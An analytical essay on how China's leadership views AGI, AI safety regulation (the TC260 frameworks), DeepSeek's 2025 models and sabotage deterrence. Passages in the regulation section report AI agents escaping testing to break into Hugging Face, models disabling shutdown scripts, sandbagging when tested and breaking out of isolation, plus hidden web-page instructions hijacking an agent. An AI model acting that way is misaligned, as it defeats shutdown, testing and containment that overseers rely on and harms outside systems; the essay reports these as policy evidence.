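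Beijing might have a secret AGI programme. Chan doubts it, because officials use the term AGI openly and let company founders talk about it all the time. This is weak evidence, since a government with a secret programme would attract attention if it suddenly silenced the founders. Chips are better evidence against one, because a programme large enough to matter would need a great many of them, and Alibaba and Tencent would notice if theirs disappeared.

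### Founders and the Politburo

Some Chinese founders sound as committed to AGI as founders in California. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot after the attempt to reach it. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects AI to go beyond AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. He is also interested for commercial reasons, arguing that about half of the world's economic output goes on wages, so AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

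Other businessmen are unconvinced. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the best current AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, wants China to use AI on practical problems and leave questions about superhuman existence to the Americans. Xi could find a respected businessman to support almost any view. China's leaders have met several of these men, including Liang, but the meetings don't show that anyone was persuaded.

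Company leaders and scientists are more useful as evidence of what the Politburo is likely to hear. Chan finds that they seldom give the very short timelines common among American executives. A senior DeepSeek researcher, for example, warned that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years. Chinese technologists also tend to think they can catch up after a late start. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued in 2026 that once someone shows a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and in some areas do better, as they did with electric cars. A leader who believed this would see an American AGI as a damaging and embarrassing setback, but probably one from which China could recover.

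Some advisers do speak of AI in terms of great-power rivalry. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, called it "a strategic high ground in great power competition" in a February 2025 People's Daily article, translated as *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the country that leads in AI gains "greater discourse power", meaning more influence over what the world discusses and which rules it adopts. He then discussed medical diagnosis, personalised teaching and traffic control, whereas an American writing about a decisive advantage would more likely have mentioned missiles.

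### Another idea of AGI

Chinese scientists who do want AGI often imagine reaching it by a different route. Many people at the leading American companies expect to reach it mostly through better software. An AI becomes good enough at programming and research to help build a successor that is better at both, which then builds the next one, so progress speeds up. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason some Americans think a lead of a few months could become permanent.

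Qian finds that many Chinese scientists and founders envision AI learning in a loop that runs through the physical world. In the account of Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The system chooses an action using a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change when it acts. It observes the result, learns from it and adjusts its own model before acting again. Zhang Bo, who pioneered research on AI with bodies in China in the 1980s, thinks AI must learn first from talking to people, then from acting in virtual worlds and finally from the physical world.

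Chinese opinion is divided on this. DeepSeek has shown little interest in robots, and Z.ai itself focuses on programming. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, considers robots crucial but expects large models to be the foundation. The loop also suits China, which has plenty of factories but not enough advanced chips. Qian suspects that the shortage and the theory developed together. She says much the same of the Americans, who have the chips but fewer factories, and believe in a route that needs chips.

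These ideas have reached the leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo at the April 2025 session, thinks AGI will take more than processing data. According to Qian, he expects it to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust as they change. The official summary of the session doesn't give his views on AGI. However, the Five-Year Plan mentions embodied AI, AI that combines text and images, AI agents and groups of agents that work together in the same sentence as the search for paths to AGI. Chinese scientists had been describing the way to AGI in similar terms for a couple of years.

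If China's leaders believed this account, they could respond calmly to news that an American model had become excellent at writing software, because they would think that robots still needed years to learn about the world and that China makes a lot of robots. If the American theory of how AGI will arrive is right, that calm would be a serious mistake. An American scenario in which a programming breakthrough immediately alarms Beijing assumes that China's leaders share that theory.

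American analysts can make the opposite mistake if they only look for the word AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Many Americans would call both early forms of recursive self-improvement, but Qian notes that neither organisation used that term. Chinese companies automate programming because it saves time and money, and they could get quite far along the American route without Beijing deciding to take it.

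### Signs of a change of mind

Qian describes Beijing in 2026 as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon). The clearest sign of this curiosity is the Five-Year Plan, which dates from March and so can't reflect anything American models did later in the year.

Evidence from the following months is mixed. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi again promoted open-source AI and described AI as a public good. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressured them to stop publishing their models, even as news reports indicated that Beijing was considering limiting exports of the most advanced ones. In October the Party and the cabinet were still urging traditional industries to adopt AI and warning officials against blind investment.

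Export limits would reverse one of Chan's three choices, but they would be weak evidence that Beijing now believed AGI would be decisive. Officials might impose them because they feared that foreigners would use Chinese models for hacking, or because they wanted something to trade for American chips. ChinaTalk suggested watching for a radical centralisation of resources together with a change in the tone of public statements. A change in tone alone could be aimed at foreign audiences or at local officials looking for a slogan.

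Centralisation would be stronger evidence that China's leaders think AGI is near and decisive. Taking chips away from Alibaba and Tencent would damage the companies that are spreading AI through the economy, which has been Beijing's main aim for AI so far. Beijing would have little reason to do that if it only wanted better factories. A dedicated national programme with a large budget, a deadline and a senior official in charge would also be strong evidence, especially if Beijing dropped its limits on imported chips to supply it. An institute with AGI in its name would not be, since China has had several for years.

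## What dangers do Chinese leaders and experts see in AI?

Chinese leaders can fear AI without expecting AGI soon. Officials have warned about models that produce forbidden speech, foreign governments that cut off chip supplies, AI-assisted hacking and, since 2024, AI that escapes human control. A scenario writer needs to know which of these fears Beijing would act on, because leaders who took loss of control seriously might slow a Chinese programme down. They would also have reason to fear an American AGI even if Washington never meant to use it against them.

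### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety, which deals with harm from the system itself, from security, which deals with attackers and enemies, but Chinese officials seldom make this distinction.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech to the World AI Conference, Xi (2026) used 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", five times in one paragraph. The first two uses are about keeping AI under control and preventing its abuse. The other three are about national security, a concept he accuses unnamed countries of overstretching. The official translation uses "secure" and "security" in that paragraph, but "safe, secure" later in the speech. Jeffrey Ding uses "safety/security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

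Chinese regulators treat these dangers as one subject. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the internet regulator. Within four pages, its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers models that deceive their testers, training data that leads a model to output illegal information, and countries that use export controls to cut off other countries' access to chips. Illegal information in China includes much political speech, and TC260 discusses it together with aligning a model's values, so alignment here is partly what an American engineer means by it and partly compliance with censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key parts of the Chinese state's view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

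"Controllable" (可控) is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), a newsletter from a research group in Beijing and Singapore, interpreted the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", which appeared in an essay on national security, as a sign of concern about losing control of AI. The slogan alone is weak evidence of that concern. "Loss of control" (失控) is more specific, though officials don't always use it to mean the same thing either.

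### Official warnings, 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting on long-term economic policy, and called for a system to supervise AI 安全 (a word that covers both safety and security). This appears in a passage on public hazards, alongside industrial accidents, food and drugs, and biological safety, so the Party probably had more than censorship in mind. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

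Regulators soon became more specific. In the first version of the framework, published that September, TC260 (2024) did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls this China's first explicit scenario of that kind.

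Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who chairs the Party's science commission, warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). He compared AI to a car whose driver has to trust the brakes before pressing the accelerator, which makes safety a condition for going faster. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The published summary doesn't specify what kind of emergency he meant.

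In September 2025 TC260 revised its framework to add a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence to the scenario and to make preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that this was meant to guard against threats to human survival. TC260 also began to grade risks, and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious.

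None of this was binding on companies. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the second framework was voluntary but thought it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said the regulator was in no rush to write new binding rules and kept its influence through these annual updates.

### Agents in 2026

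AI's dangers became less theoretical in March 2026, when Chinese users took up OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's computer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

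In May, China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry issued rules for AI agents. The agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk, told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and left final decisions to users. Operational loss of control could be as ordinary as an agent deleting the wrong files. It has little to do with an AI that seeks power, though regulators use "loss of control" for both.

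Xi mentioned loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in January. According to Arcesati, his July speech was the first time he is known to have applied the idea to AI specifically. He wanted AI to remain "always under human control" and called for constantly improving safeguards against losing that control. Arcesati doubts that this amounts to worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's own judgment and power.

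That same month, OpenAI agents escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters report (2026). Two weeks later TC260 released its third framework. One box in the framework describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name a company, but the last case closely resembles the Hugging Face attack.

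TC260 also warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee or control. Chinese laboratories have mostly avoided that term for their own work, so its use by a standards committee under the internet regulator is notable. But the third framework draws partly on Xi's speech. TC260 copied his sentence on human control almost word for word, so that sentence is not a separate sign of alarm, and the preface takes up four questions he posed. The box on incidents and the warning about self-improvement have no counterpart in the speech, so they are better evidence of what the regulators themselves think.

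Chen Yixin, the state security minister, was worried about what Americans could do with AI, rather than about AI escaping human control, as TC260 was. The day before the framework came out, he wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. News of an American AGI could easily raise both fears in Beijing at once, and they call for different responses. If the Americans might lose control, Beijing would want them to have better safeguards, but those safeguards would not reassure a minister who feared a deliberate attack.

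### Which experts, and who listens

Several of the Chinese scientists who worry most about AI are well connected. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, the group asked that no AI system copy or improve itself without human approval, or take actions to increase its power unduly. The group held its fifth meeting in London in April 2026. According to Zhang's institute, the signatories warned that groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

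Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua who also signed the Beijing statement, has led the expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, now chairs a new group on AI safety standards, which gives him more direct influence over what companies must do than signing a statement would.

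Others, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, give extreme risks much less attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank discussed loss of control over AGI in a long report but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely soon. This position is coherent for anyone who thinks AGI is far off, and it is closer than Zeng's to what the state has regulated. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". Two officials could therefore both list loss of control as a risk, but one might give it such low priority that they never act on it.

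How much these scientists influence policy is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on Matt Sheehan's research to describe academics, journalists and company researchers who study foreign debates and bring ideas from them into regulation. According to Geopolitechs, academic debate has had limited influence on policy. The first framework gives some support to the former view. It included the risks of AI copying itself and seeking power six months after the scientists' statement did, so the ideas probably reached its drafters. But the framework is voluntary, and getting an idea into law is harder.

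The experts who attend international meetings may also be a small and unusual group. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that worrying about AI is a career in San Francisco or London but "more of a hobby" in China, where independent safety work "has basically no money". A foreigner who meets the same few scientists at every conference could overestimate how common their views are. The foreigner could also underestimate this, because the lack of money keeps people who share those views out of the field.

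### What the laboratories do

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association, a network of existing organisations, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and has mostly spoken for China abroad. At the World AI Conference that July, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

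In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. CAICT, a state-linked research academy, tests models from companies that accept its invitation to register (Ding, 2026, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Such voluntary testing tends to attract companies that expect to do well.

The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. A later model, Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026.

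Some laboratories have become more careful since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September, followed in October by a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. A staged release delays a company's product, and cyber restrictions can drive away legitimate security researchers, so these steps are stronger evidence of concern than signing a commitment. But they mainly address misuse. Concordia's monitoring of frontier models found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Companies have a commercial reason to stop criminals from using their products and much less reason to study whether a model would resist being shut down.

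### Is it cheap talk?

Beijing gives up almost nothing by warning about AI, and it has a motive to do so, because any caution the warnings inspire in the United States helps China catch up. But in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked American laboratories to slow down, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, adds that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". If Beijing's only aim were to slow the Americans down, it would have welcomed Amodei's request.

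Beijing may have objected because it thought the plan would protect the American lead. The next day, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, reconciles the two statements by arguing that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Her argument is plausible, but the belief she describes is also convenient for Beijing, because it lets Beijing acknowledge a danger while leaving others to make the sacrifices needed to reduce it.

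The timing also fits poorly with the cheap-talk theory. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalls that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and became more vocal about it as those models approached the frontier. If China were raising safety concerns to gain time to catch up, it should have been most vocal when it was furthest behind. However, Lu suggests another self-interested motive. China now wants foreign customers and international influence, so it has to show that it shares foreign concerns.

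A better test of how seriously Beijing takes a danger is whether it will burden its AI industry to address it, as it has done before. Since 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass an official assessment, which covers political content, before offering a chatbot to the public. Officials accepted delays and worse products in return for control over speech. Beijing has also restricted AI companions for minors, at some cost to the companies that sell them.

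Beijing has not yet done as much about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no new duties, and TC260 still calls AI innovation the first priority. The government has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Tse says would be the world's first. If the final text forced companies to delay or withdraw profitable agents, it would be the best evidence so far that Beijing's stated concern about loss of control is sincere.

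Open-weight models would be a harder test of how much Chinese leaders fear misuse. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy after release. Xi still promoted open source in July. China gains a lot from it, since roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face use Chinese base models, according to Trivium. A leadership badly frightened of misuse would have to consider giving some of this up. But there is also a safety argument for openness. TC260 complains that outsiders can't inspect closed models, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the July attack because more restricted American models had proved less helpful. The AI export controls China introduced in the autumn do not end open releases, according to Concordia.

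American analysts should apply the same test to Washington, because a lack of binding rules is poor evidence that nobody in a government fears AI. Lee quotes President Trump calling efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", yet many American officials worry about the technology.

The published record is more informative about Chinese regulators than about Xi. Standards officials have described specific ways in which models misbehave, while Xi has given general instructions that either a frightened or a merely prudent leader could have approved. His January remark to the Politburo is a little more informative than his July speech because he was addressing colleagues rather than foreign guests, but outsiders know it only from an official account. A major AI accident in China might reveal more about what he fears. Schaefer thinks only such an accident could turn Beijing against open releases,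 but judging by its handling of COVID-19, she expects the government to become more closed rather than share what happened.

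## What did DeepSeek's 2025 release reveal about Western assumptions?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published two strong open-weight models, V3 in late December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Anyone could download them and measure how good they were, which left less room for interpretation than Chinese speeches and regulations do. Americans could therefore check many of their long-standing predictions about how far behind Chinese AI would be and why. The models are much weaker evidence of what Beijing wants, although some Americans took them as proof of a race.

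### What Americans expected

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese language models were "at best comparable to the second tier of US labs", though he thought China could still catch up (chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*). He expected American labs by default "to be years ahead", with an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power if they could keep their discoveries secret (chapter *Lock Down the Labs*). He also expected open models to fall further behind because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods.

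Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once put China two to three years behind the United States in AI, but he changed his mind before DeepSeek became famous. Mao and Patel (2024) report in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* that he told a Harvard audience in November 2024 that the United States was falling behind. He said that he and others had expected to hold China back by restricting its hardware, "and it worked for a while", but he thought China had overcome the restrictions with government subsidies and powerful chips of its own.

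American officials had begun restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. That September, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the thinking behind the controls, which was that they would push China back while American investment sped the United States towards AGI, and that whoever got there first would dominate for a century. CSIS also warns that the strategy lacks well-defined measures of success. People could therefore look at the same Chinese model and disagree about whether the controls had failed.

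### What DeepSeek released

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it saves a great deal of computing by using only 37 billion of them to process each small piece of text. The company claimed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3's results on a range of standard tests were comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models.

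R1 is a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by trial and error. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether the final answers were right and in the required format. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above average. Nobody showed it how to reason in this stage, yet its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent.

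R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, so the team trained R1 with additional examples and rewards. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered V3 the real innovation when he wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* days after the release. He thought R1 essentially replicated o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown the previous September.

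### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company stated that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Because the figure counts only assumed rent, it also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. Guo and colleagues later used the same method to estimate that R1 cost an additional $294,000, again excluding their preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

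Many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If so, its total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's.

He also argued that V3 was no cheaper than expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that a model as good as V3 needed at most about half the computing power of the American models. V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier and still be on trend. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure within his range, V3 cost slightly less than a fifth as much.

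Amodei runs a competitor and guessed the rate at which costs fall, so his conclusion that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best" is not a neutral measurement. But DeepSeek's own description of its figure supports his main objection, that people were comparing the cost of one training run with a company's whole budget.

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. No company had ever lost more in a day. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported that investors feared cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Analysts at Cantor, a financial firm, told clients that the industry would want more computing power, not less.

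DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, so the cost was already public when the market fell. Since then, DeepSeek had released R1, and over the weekend its app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American download chart. A price fall on that scale shows how surprised investors were, but they may still have misunderstood the technology.

### Which assumptions failed?

The table separates the stronger and weaker versions of each assumption, because DeepSeek often contradicted one and left the other standing.

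| Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Chinese models are years behind American ones | Contradicted |
| Chinese models are behind American ones | Supported |
| Only a company with an enormous computing budget can get close to the best models | Contradicted |
| Reaching AGI takes vast computing power | Untested |
| Export controls stop China from getting close to the best models | Contradicted |
| Export controls will stop China from reaching AGI first | Untested |
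| The state funds and directs China's leading laboratories | Contradicted for DeepSeek, up to the release |
| Secrecy will leave open models far behind | Contradicted so far |
| Beijing is racing to build AGI | Untested |

Amodei thought V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. R1 came out about four months after the first version of o1. He expected reasoning models to become harder to copy as companies spent more on them, and predicted that the period when several companies could make good ones would soon end. It had not ended by early 2026, at least in China, where CNAS counted seven or more developers with advanced systems.

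Chinese models have stayed behind American ones, though. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. The best American model won on almost every test, with especially large leads in software engineering and cybersecurity. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so outside confirmation of its findings is useful. Epoch AI, an independent research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Chan told Congress in 2026 that the lag was "several months or more". A scenario that puts Beijing six months behind is therefore much easier to defend than one that puts it three years behind.

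How closely a company follows the leader may not show how fast it could progress alone. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and Anthropic now presents such copying as one of the main ways Chinese companies keep up. DeepSeek denied deliberately doing this for V3's underlying model. But Guo and colleagues admit that the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. This also weakens the claim that R1-Zero taught itself to reason, since it started from a model that had already seen a lot of worked reasoning. If copying matters as much as Anthropic thinks, Chinese companies could stay a few months behind for years and still find it hard to take the lead.

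DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months, which is strong evidence that a skilled team could get near the frontier with a modest training run. It is poor evidence about how much computing power it takes to get there first, because the leader has to spend computing power on ideas that don't work, while a follower already knows that a product like o1 is possible.

Cheaper training didn't make American companies spend less. Amodei had predicted this, arguing that a company that can train the same model for half the price will usually spend the savings on a better one. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek's success with a few thousand chips can't settle whether AI that capable will need millions, and heavy American spending shows only what the companies believe.

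DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American export controls of 2022 and could sell to China until Washington closed the loophole in October 2023. V3 is therefore a better test of the first controls than of the stricter ones that followed. The first controls failed if they were meant to stop a Chinese company from building a model this good. Schmidt's explanation doesn't fit this case, because DeepSeek used American chips rather than Chinese ones.

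The controls probably affected how DeepSeek worked. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the unrestricted version, and DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into hiding communication delays between chips. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for the company's innovations. He may be right, since every lab wants efficient training, but engineers with slower connections have more reason to work on this problem.

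DeepSeek's own statements suggest the shortage was real. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate to a Chinese audience, except perhaps to excuse falling behind. In a December 2025 paper on a later model, the company attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to training it with less computing power than leading competitors used. Chan likewise finds that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, lack computing power, because of both the controls and a shortage of capital.

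Amodei argued that the export controls only had to keep China from getting millions of chips, and were never meant to stop it from getting tens of thousands. This is a reasonable defence, and it gives the policy something like the measure of success that CSIS found missing. If a Chinese company assembled a million advanced foreign chips, Amodei would have to concede that the controls had failed.

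*State direction.* DeepSeek's only investor was its parent company, a hedge fund called High-Flyer. ChinaTalk reports that Liang complained about Chinese venture capitalists who wanted quick profits. Two months before R1 came out, Schmidt had credited Chinese progress partly to state subsidies, yet the most successful Chinese lab that winter was a rich financier's project. An American scenario in which China advances only when the Politburo orders it to would not have included a lab like DeepSeek.

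The state took an interest after the release, and within weeks Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi. ChinaTalk's Skeptic noted that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. Liang's meeting with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report, which later promised wider use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. If Liang asked for help building AGI, the report does not reflect it.

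In early 2025, the American press also reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports. If these reports are accurate, DeepSeek had become too valuable for the government to leave entirely alone. Officials may have feared that staff would take jobs abroad, reveal what they knew, or be detained by foreign governments. Any of these would worry a government that wanted a strong AI industry, whatever it thought about AGI.

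In 2024 Aschenbrenner correctly identified reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training used for R1, as one of the techniques that American labs were developing in private. He thought China would get stuck without such breakthroughs and feared that it would steal them. Instead, seven months later, a Chinese company published a method of this kind and gave away the resulting model.

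His forecast was conditional, because he also thought American labs guarded their secrets very badly. A defender could therefore attribute DeepSeek's success to a leak, but there is no public evidence that it stole the method, and OpenAI had already revealed the most useful fact by selling access to o1. The theory also becomes impossible to disprove if its defenders treat a Chinese lag as proof that secrecy works and a Chinese success as proof that secrets leaked.

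DeepSeek published its models and much of its method, but outsiders had to rely on press reports for the number of chips it owned. So an analyst could know the model in detail and still be unsure how quickly the company could build the next one.

### Proof of a race?

David Sacks, President Trump's choice to lead White House AI policy, wrote that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive". He added that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's order on AI safety the week before. In May 2025 Hannas and colleagues concluded from DeepSeek that the gap between American and Chinese AI was narrower than people had imagined, and that the United States had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. The release supports both conclusions well. They also called it "confirmation" that the two countries were racing to build AGI, but a good model from a privately funded company is not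 evidence of what China's government wants.

Amodei, who had argued for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier, wrote that the release made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". If DeepSeek had produced a poor model, supporters could have said the controls were working and should continue. Amodei's claim about the controls can be tested because he set a threshold of millions of chips, but nothing DeepSeek could plausibly have released that January would have tested his view of Beijing.

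ChinaTalk was more cautious and found that excitement in China was mostly leading to applications, with companies adding DeepSeek to products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners. This is weak evidence about any longer-term plan, since Beijing could also want AGI.

Later scenarios accepted that the gap was smaller more readily than they accepted the other lessons of DeepSeek's release. *AI 2027*, published less than three months after R1, came close to later estimates of the gap. But its China still relied on nationalisation and theft, although DeepSeek had just got close to the American labs without nationalisation and apparently without theft. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic also accepted a gap of only months, but attributed China's progress largely to smuggling and copying. Both may prove right about the future, but a writer who has learned only that the gap is smaller can still be surprised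 by a Chinese company that acts on its own.

Aschenbrenner's essay has a similarly mixed record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the forecasts that came with dates and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected security to tighten, but Washington has loosened some export controls. If he could misjudge his own government's response to AI, there is little reason to trust his forecast of Beijing's.

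The release may have changed beliefs in China more than it revealed them. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor who had called believers in AGI delusional a year earlier, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". If Chinese leaders had the same reaction, they might have become more willing to fund an AGI programme. They could also have concluded that a private company with a few thousand chips can catch up within months, which would make an American lead less frightening.

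## Would China sabotage or attack to stop an American lead?

DeepSeek's success gave China's leaders a reason to think they could catch up with the United States. If they lost that confidence, they might try to stop the Americans instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that they would. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

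They named their theory of deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. They argue partly against Americans who want to build superintelligence first and keep a monopoly on it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument, says rivals "would not stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent".

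*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation the AI powers are already in, because sabotage is relatively easy. The version in TIME predicts that MAIM will become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility". The TIME wording is easier to defend, since nobody has shown that Beijing has considered such a threat. But it also repeats the idea of "waking up" found in Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*.

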